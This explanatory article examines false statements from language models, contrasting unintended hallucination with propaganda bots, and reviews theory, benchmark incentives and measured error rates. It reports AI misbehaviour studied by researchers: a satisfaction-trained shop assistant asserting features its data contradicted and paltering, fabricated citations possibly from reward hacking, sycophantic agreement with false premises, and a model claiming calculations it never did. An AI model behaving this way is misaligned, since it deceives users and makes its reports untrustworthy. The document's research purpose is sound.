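# Misinformation from language models: confident fabrication and deliberately biased propaganda bots

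## What counts as misinformation when nobody meant to deceive?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. Some of the text they produce is false, for two broad reasons. In fabrication, which engineers usually call hallucination, a model states a plausible falsehood as fact, although nobody wanted it to. In propaganda, people direct or train a model to spread a slanted or false message. A propaganda bot is a model, or a set of accounts that a model runs, set up to push a chosen political line.

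Fabrication and propaganda can produce the same false sentence. A voter might ask a chatbot how the count went in a regional election where officials counted every postal ballot. The answer might include the sentence "The commission threw out 40,000 postal ballots from the northern districts." The model may have invented it, because few pages describe the election and such a sentence is a likely reply to the question. The chatbot may have searched the web, found a site that a losing party had filled with stories of fraud, and repeated one. Or the company behind the chatbot may support that party and have trained the model to answer this way.

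The voter cannot tell which of these happened, because the sentence is equally fluent and confident-sounding in every case, and whoever believes it ends up with the same false belief. For an engineer, the cases call for different repairs. Teaching a model to decline when it lacks information should reduce invention, but it does little when the model relies on the party's website, because then the model does have a source. Choosing better sources helps in that case. If the company wanted the sentence in the answer, it is unlikely to make either repair unless outsiders discover what it did.

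### Making a language model

A false sentence can enter at several stages of a model's development, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in order. Developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes a wrong prediction, the training software adjusts its weights, or parameters, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text, true or false, in the same style.

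Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a set manner and rules. One part is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training software rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Neither technique requires the examples or the preferred answers to be accurate. A model can be fine-tuned on party editorials as easily as on medical textbooks. Fine-tuning also takes less computing power than pretraining, so a group that could never build a model may still be able to slant one.

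Such a group needs a model it can alter. People use a closed model through a website or a programming interface, and its developer can change the model or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter a copy, and nobody can recall it. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) states that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in November 2025.

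The finished product usually contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Web access allows retrieval, in which the system looks up documents, usually through a search engine, and answers from them. Retrieval brings in facts newer than the training text, but also partisan sources such as the losing party's website.

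### Early warnings, 2019 to 2022

The fear of deliberate misuse came first. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose. It held back the full version, saying that people might use it to mass-produce misleading news, impersonate others or write spam. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in stages, while some researchers complained that it was exaggerating the danger. That November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

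By 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, had tested a stronger model, GPT-3, on writing tasks from disinformation campaigns, such as rewriting a news story to fit a chosen slant. Its report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, concluded that the model was most useful to a propagandist when a person chose and edited what it wrote.

In November 2022, Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and reference works to help users summarise research and write articles. Users soon began sharing confident scientific prose it had produced with invented content and references, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later. The warnings of 2019 and 2021 had been about people using models with bad intent. Nobody with such intent was behind Galactica's falsehoods,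 and the existing terms for false information barely covered that case.

### Intent, lying and bullshit

That vocabulary sorts falsehoods by what the speaker meant. *Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report for the Council of Europe, gave it an influential form: mis-information is false but not meant to harm, dis-information is false and shared to cause harm, and mal-information is genuine but shared to cause harm. An invented sentence about postal ballots counts as mis-information almost by default, since nobody meant anything by it. The copy from the party's website is harder to place, because the party meant harm but the chatbot's makers did not. Shao (2025), in *Beyond Misinformation*, quotes the communication researcher Schäfer as saying that the old distinction blurs when a non-human agent produces the falsehood without clear intent.

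Shao defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, including deliberate deception. A close variant is the most practical for language models. It defines misinformation as false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation as such content spread in order to deceive. The ballot sentence is then misinformation however it arose, but calling it disinformation requires identifying a person or organisation that aimed to deceive. The definitions include "misleading" because a slanted text can consist entirely of true sentences.

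People also disagree about whether the model itself can be the deceiver. A lie is usually defined as an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe, so a program without beliefs or intentions cannot tell one. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that this definition is too narrow, because the harm of a lie does not depend on the liar's state of mind. It redefines an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. A more exact version of the definition uses a counterfactual test, which asks whether the statement would have been different if the facts had been different. In this sense, a model that makes up a number at random does not lie, but a model that a party has trained to allege fraud does, at least if the party's benefit counts as the speaker's,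 because it will allege fraud whether or not officials discarded any ballots.

Random invention seems closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in a 1986 essay, called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and wants only to make an impression. In 2024 the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output, even when the output is correct. If it has no intentions, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design directs them toward sounding human. They called this indifference "soft" bullshit and were confident that ChatGPT produces it. They were more tentative in accusing it of "hard" bullshit, which requires an intent to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.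 *The Polite Liar* (2025) allows for "bullshit without bullshitter" by treating bullshit as a way of producing assertions in which they are rewarded for seeming convincing, whether or not they are accurate.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that Frankfurt's complaint about bullshit was a moral one about people with ulterior motives, and that it fails without such a motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true but is not bullshitting anybody. Routledge also denies that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth. A compass responds only to the earth's magnetic field and still helps a walker find geographic north; similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. The argument about motive is mostly about what the word "bullshit" means, and it doesn't help a voter who ends up with a false belief. The compass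 argument is better because it makes a model's connection to the truth a matter of degree, depending on how much good text the model learned from. A model has plenty of such text about Shakespeare but may have almost none about a regional postal count.

Evidence from inside language models also counts against judging everything they write the same way. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of the company's own model. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they could see the model computing an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they could find no trace. They also called this "bullshitting", in Frankfurt's sense.

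Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a quantity. For each of many statements they estimated *p*, the probability that the model internally gives to the statement being true, and recorded *y*, which is 1 if the model then asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *r* is the correlation between the two. If the model asserts what it rates as likely and denies the rest, *r* is near +1 and the index is near 0. A model that systematically asserts the opposite of what it rates as likely has an *r* near −1, and the index is again near 0, since a liar too has to follow the truth. The index approaches 1 only when assertions have nothing to do with internal estimates. An honest mistake, where the model's estimate is itself wrong and the answer follows it, scores low.

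The researchers tested this in a simulated shop, where an assistant answered customers' questions about a feature of the cheapest product. They controlled whether the assistant's information showed the feature as present, showed it as absent, or omitted it. Before reinforcement learning from human feedback, Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model, claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and 11.8% of cases where its information showed the feature was absent. After this training, which rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. The model's answers had become detached from its internal estimates, which had not deteriorated to the same extent.

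The rates should not be applied to current chatbots, because the models were small and are now old, the training rewarded only satisfaction, and *p* (the probability of the first token of a multiple-choice answer) is a rough stand-in for belief. But the direction of the result matters for the philosophical dispute. If post-training can raise a model's indifference to truth this much, then next-word prediction alone does not determine how indifferent a model is, and different training could presumably make it less so.

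### Falsehood without a guilty mind

Regulators and companies that want a rule can't wait for philosophers to agree about machine intentions, so Evans and colleagues proposed one that doesn't depend on them. They call a statement a "negligent falsehood" if it is unacceptably likely to be false and it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this. Negligence depends on what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the subject, and what standard of evidence the field expects. The rule becomes stricter as the technology improves, so an error that was excusable in 2021 may not be excusable now.

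They considered requiring honesty instead, meaning that a system asserts only what it believes, but rejected it as the sole standard. Nobody knows how to determine what an arbitrary system believes, and a developer could satisfy the rule by building a system that believes convenient falsehoods. Checking truthfulness only requires comparing a system's statements with the facts.

Evans and colleagues trace falsehoods to developers who do not build for truth, principals (the people or organisations a system works for) who instruct or otherwise cause it to say false things, and outside sources that mislead it. These three causes match the routes of the ballot sentence fairly well. Evans and colleagues would impose no sanction where an outside source was to blame, since such a falsehood was probably not negligent. That looks too generous for a chatbot that picks its own sources from the open web.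 If the party's website has a public record of inventing stories, it was feasible to recognise the risk, so repeating its claim is negligent by their own test.

A harder problem is deciding who should judge truthfulness. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the bodies that do so and use them for censorship or propaganda. This danger is greatest for political falsehoods, the kind at issue here. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that the standard for truth is also doubtful, because what developers call "ground truth" is often just agreement with the training data, and a statement can pass for true because it is repeated across the internet.

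The standard also misses misleading truths. Liang and colleagues measured how paltering, which means selecting true statements to mislead, affected customers' choices. After the satisfaction training, it worsened those choices more than claims without evidence did (a coefficient of −0.89 against −0.53). Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading truths, but they judged this wider ideal too vague to enforce and settled for a rule against false statements, which a careful propaganda bot could follow while still misleading people.

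Communication researchers have approached the question through the audience. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Shao (2025) separates the supply of hallucinations (how systems generate false answers) from the demand for them (how people interpret and pass them on). On the supply side, Shao compares the training data, the training process and the checks on output to slices of Swiss cheese. Each is an imperfect barrier, and an error reaches the public when the holes line up. Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" because the models work by predicting probable words, and places them at the end of a scale where human control is weakest.

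The essay's opening case does not fit that description well. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, presented an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The model repeated a joke written by a person, so its error was failing to judge a source, which requires a different fix from making things up.

Wachter and colleagues dispute that human control is weak. They call the typical output of chatbots "careless speech", confident text with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biases that do more damage over time than spectacular fabrications, and they attribute these faults to providers' design choices. Providers pursue truthfulness alongside helpfulness, profitability and customer numbers, and the people who rate answers in training tend to prefer assertive ones. Wachter and colleagues would give providers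 a legal duty to reduce careless speech, which raises a question courts also face, whether someone can be at fault without intent. They share Shao's doubt that engineers can remove every error from a general-purpose model. But a minimum error rate, if there is one, applies to a model that has to answer, and the provider decides whether the model may decline.

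## Why do language models state false things with confidence?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, base models, which have only been through pretraining, have a minimum error rate. The proof starts from answers like those DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model, gave when the researchers asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

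*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, revised version in *Nature*) explains confident false statements in two steps. Pretraining makes models prone to inventing facts, even when the training text contains no errors. Post-training could remove most of this tendency, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

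### Writing is harder than judging

A model that writes only true sentences must in some sense be able to tell true sentences from false ones. Kalai and colleagues formalize this idea by also having the model classify texts as valid or invalid. They prove that a model that classifies poorly must also generate errors.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into *V*, the valid ones, and *E*, the errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. In the judging task, half of the texts come from the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every text a probability. It passes a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let *m* be the share of texts that this judge misclassifies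 and *g* the share of errors in what the model writes. Then

*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

When the last two terms are small, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging.

The factor of two comes from counting the judge's mistakes. Sometimes the judge accepts a false text. Because errors make up half of the judging task, that text appears there with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|), but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as large. The judge can also reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose such texts make up a tenth of the training data, and so add a twentieth to *m*. About a tenth of a calibrated model's output also consists of texts below the threshold. Little of that tenth can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability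 of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors, and their share of the output is again about twice what the judge's mistakes added to *m*.

Calibration in this proof means that texts above the threshold make up the same share of the model's output as of the training data, and *δ* is the gap between the two shares. Pretraining keeps this gap small. If the model gave those texts too much or too little probability as a group, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and pretraining adjusts the weights until no such easy improvement remains. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

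The other condition is that there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The bound also depends on how hard it is to tell right answers from wrong ones. Correct spelling follows patterns, so a good model rarely misjudges it, and the bound falls to almost zero. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, a model can do no better than a coin flip at judging whether a date is correct, and if it writes a date anyway, it will nearly always be wrong.

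### Facts that appear once

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate that number with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If many items appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. It will get almost all of those wrong if it answers, so its error rate should be at least about 20%. The full theorem subtracts a few corrections, which total about two percentage points here for a perfectly calibrated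 model, so the minimum error rate is 18%. With only 10,000 statements, the corrections would exceed the 20%, and the theorem would give no minimum. The model may correctly remember many of the birthdays mentioned once, which are used only to estimate how often questions will concern birthdays it has never seen.

Models are more likely to get a fact wrong if it is rare in their training data, like the result of a regional postal count that perhaps one local newspaper reported. They rarely get the capital of France wrong. But rarity does not explain every invention. Published books and articles usually appear in several places, such as web pages, reference lists and catalogues, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. A poor fit between model and task also explains why DeepSeek-V3,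 in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three. It reads text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly finds one.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about missing facts, and several techniques reduce hallucination. But developers choose their data, training methods and designs partly by scores on public benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer, so guessing never scores worse than not answering. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random gets 1/365 of a point on average, while one that says "I don't know" gets zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, scores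 chat answers out of ten. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply should get 3 or 4, while a fair one that contains factual errors should get 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers added a note to each question saying that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini began to guess as well. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. This suggests that GPT-5-mini knew at least as much as o4-mini and had scored lower before because it declined to answer most questions.

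A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs 3 and no answer earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. At 60% it loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. In general, a penalty of *L* makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

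Exam boards have long used such penalties for wrong answers, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise the model has to guess how much an error matters, because a made-up acronym does less damage than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Stating the penalty also lets the same model guess in an exam and decline to answer elsewhere when it is unsure, as people do.

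### The test on four frontier models

In February 2026 the researchers ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple check against fabrication. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; if not, it declines to answer. This works because a model that invents a date tends to invent a different one the next time. The table shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

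| Model | Rule unstated, errors cost 0 | Rule unstated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

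The first column shows ordinary accuracy, where the check lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 percentage points, although it also reduced every model's errors. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. With an open rubric, the check raised every score at every penalty the researchers tried.

The third column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain there comes from a second attempt, not from caution. When errors carry no penalty, declining to answer makes no sense, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers. The second column also shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the model isn't told about it. Stating the rule still matters, because it lets a single model do well under all the rules.

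Stating the penalty for wrong answers did not make the models cautious enough. They mostly declined more questions as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative average scores without the check. Each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric might still bluff in ordinary conversation.

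The experiment did not train any models under the new rules. It shows what a developer would gain by adopting a remedy, but not how far scoring caused the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to answering that question by comparing twelve saved versions of open-weight models, from base models through successive stages of post-training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the base models, and had a much larger effect than asking for an equally long answer.

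One would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. A simple program that scored only the surface features of citations rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, because it contained more of those features. But Naboulsi had predicted before the experiment that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models may also just have been following the instruction to cite. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and proving it would require changing the reward during training.

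The incentive account also somewhat understates developers' responsibility. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and they attribute much of the problem to benchmarks that the whole field shares. But a company can penalise errors in its own training regardless of how leaderboards score them. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions and got a lower accuracy score as a result, which suggests that OpenAI had already begun to do this.

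### What tips a model towards answering

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a model never chooses whether to answer, because it only computes the next token (a word or part of a word). On this view, incentives can change the style of the output, but the model must still produce some. However, "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and a model can be more or less likely to produce it. Several experiments in 2026 examined what affects that likelihood.

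In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers each. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, not answering, and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline, and had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty or any other factor they measured. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

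To test whether a model's confidence causes it to answer or decline a question, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. They computed the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added that difference to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence, while it worked on new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. Between those two conditions, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The intervention mainly changed how readily the model answered, rather than what it knew.

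So models do have something like a threshold, as the incentive account requires, but it varies widely between models. Given the same warning, the four models in the main analysis declined between 27% and 82% of the questions, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4%. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether post-training sets these levels.

A model can also contain signs that a question has no answer and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten small models on questions that were unanswerable, for example because a needed document was missing. Before a model writes its first token, it scores every token it could begin with. The study subtracted the highest score for an opening such as "I don't know" from the highest score for any other opening. The result was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the scores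 carried information about whether a question could be answered. On average, though, the scores still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. A model processes text in a sequence of layers. The components that push the model towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push it towards declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A separate small program that used the activity of these components as input was right about when to decline 12.2 percentage points more often than the model. The main experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most invented birthdays.

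For answerable questions, the probabilities a model gives to its own words partly indicate whether its answer is wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) took the average probability over each answer and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Six small open-weight models scored between 0.73 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But in 36% of all cases, the model was wrong and its confidence was too high to flag the error. Better incentives can only teach a model to act on doubt that it registers, so they would not help in these cases.

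### Why the wording gives no warning

Hedges such as "I think" or "probably" are a poor guide to whether a language model's answer is right, even where its internal probabilities are informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a name or detail needed to answer it, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases and answered the rest. The error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones, but hedging in the wrong answers rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%.

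Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so they weakly signalled error, but the wording scored only 0.56 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The other unhedged ones were mainly flat statements, which look like knowledge to a reader. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

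One reason for the mismatch is that models learn how to hedge from human writing. A model that imitates a person's "probably" reproduces the word without the doubt that prompted it. An encyclopedia states a minor politician's date of birth as flatly as the boiling point of water, so a model that continues text in that style will do the same, whatever probability it gives to the date. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that the confidence levels models state imitate the language of their training text and do not reflect real uncertainty. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the confidence that models stated when asked correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence implied by their probabilities.

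Post-training teaches language models the raters' preference for assertive answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the reward model, the program that learns to imitate the raters' scores, inherits this preference. Nothing in ordinary pretraining counteracts it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a small model of classical Chinese through its training and found a measurable internal sign of uncertainty that never appeared in the model's wording on its own. The right training can make a model express uncertainty, as in 2022, when researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words and the statements were well calibrated.

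### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorem does not show that hallucinations are "structurally inevitable", as Shao describes them, because it covers only calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a program that does not hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. By the theorem, such a program must be badly calibrated, meaning its output does not have the same statistics as its training text, but this is no problem for people who want correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for the public, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

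A stronger-sounding proof, by Xu and colleagues in 2024, shows that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the proof counts any disagreement between the model and a function that gives the true answers as a hallucination. Under that definition, declining to answer a question that has an answer would seem to count too. The proof therefore shows that no model can know everything, but it doesn't show that a model must make false statements.

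When Asaria and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to decline whenever its own probabilities were low, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but it answered only 38% of the questions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, explain that teaching a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold things it knows, while training it only on correct answers encourages guessing. A general assistant that never stated a falsehood is possible in principle, but it would probably decline too many questions for most people to want it.

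Web search reduces the number of questions a model has to decline, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing over answering "I don't know". Search also does little to prevent calculation errors, such as miscounting letters.

### Causes the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that all the training text is true. Real training text contains falsehoods, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher, though they do not model the effect. The omission matters most for propaganda. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, the story of the 40,000 discarded ballots would no longer be a hallucination once the losing party's website was among those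 documents. Penalizing errors also gives little protection if the story appears so often in the training text that the model assigns it high confidence.

Language models sometimes make errors even when they have the right information. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, without web search, chose the wrong person in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. In many of those cases, the models gave the deciding fact correctly when asked about it separately.

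Models make similar mistakes on everyday questions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many recommend walking, although the car has to get there. Hu and colleagues argue that the common association between short distances and walking outweighs the need to bring the car. Their experiments are better evidence for this than their mathematical model, which nearly assumes the result by supposing that the rest of the question does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers. Penalties would not obviously help here, because a model that follows a strong association may not be uncertain.

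Models can also learn to state false things because training rewards them for pleasing the user. People who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, so reinforcement learning from their ratings can teach a model to accept a user's false premise even when it has the correct information. Similarly, training for user satisfaction led the shop assistant in Liang and colleagues' study to contradict its own information. This failure differs from guessing under uncertainty, and penalizing errors would correct it only if the graders checked the facts instead of recording which answer they liked.

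## How often do current chatbots give false answers?

Published error rates for chatbots from 2025 and 2026 range from 4% to 90%, mainly because the studies counted different things. Researchers at Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The figure rose to 90% when the researchers also failed answers for bias or poor choice of sources.

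The measured error rate also depends on the questions and on whether the model can search the web. Models would make almost no errors on a test full of well-known facts, but the people who build benchmarks usually leave such questions out because they don't separate good models from bad ones. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a Google test on which models did substantially better when they could search than when they relied on memory. But a model that searches can still misread a page or repeat a false claim from one.

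### One set of results, several error rates

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what models know without search and how often they guess. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones, so that only an expert should know the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and is told that declining is better than being wrong.

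A second model then grades each reply as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Three measures follow:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 61.6% and a hallucination rate of 49.8%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 38.4% of questions that the model did not get right, so it does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. The model answered about half of those questions wrongly, which is 19% of all questions, and declined or only partly answered the other 19%. Of the questions it answered outright, it got 24% wrong (19.1 out of 80.7). Its net score, the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong, is 61.6 − 19.1 = 42.5.

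The table shows the same calculation for four real models. The first three rows come from results Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, and the last comes from the current version of the test. The figures are percentages, and they are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of outright answers |
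|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | 56 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 | 46 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 2026 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 | 13 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, yet when either model gave an outright answer, it was wrong slightly more than half the time. Haiku gave fewer than half as many false answers in total because it declined most of the questions. The "Wrong" column is useful for estimating how many false answers a chatbot will give, and the last column is useful for deciding whether to believe an answer it has given. The hallucination rate measures only how readily a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

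The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which replaced the original test in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%) at its maximum setting. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it does not answer correctly, despite the instruction to decline.

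Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so they answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly. Neither is among the top three for net score, where third place is 64, so they answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can keep this rate low by declining often, even if it knows little.

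Whether Fable's results are better than Gemini's depends on how much harm an error does. The net score deducts one point for each error, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. That penalty may suit a quiz, but a pharmacist checking a dose would want a much larger one, which could put the Gemini models first.

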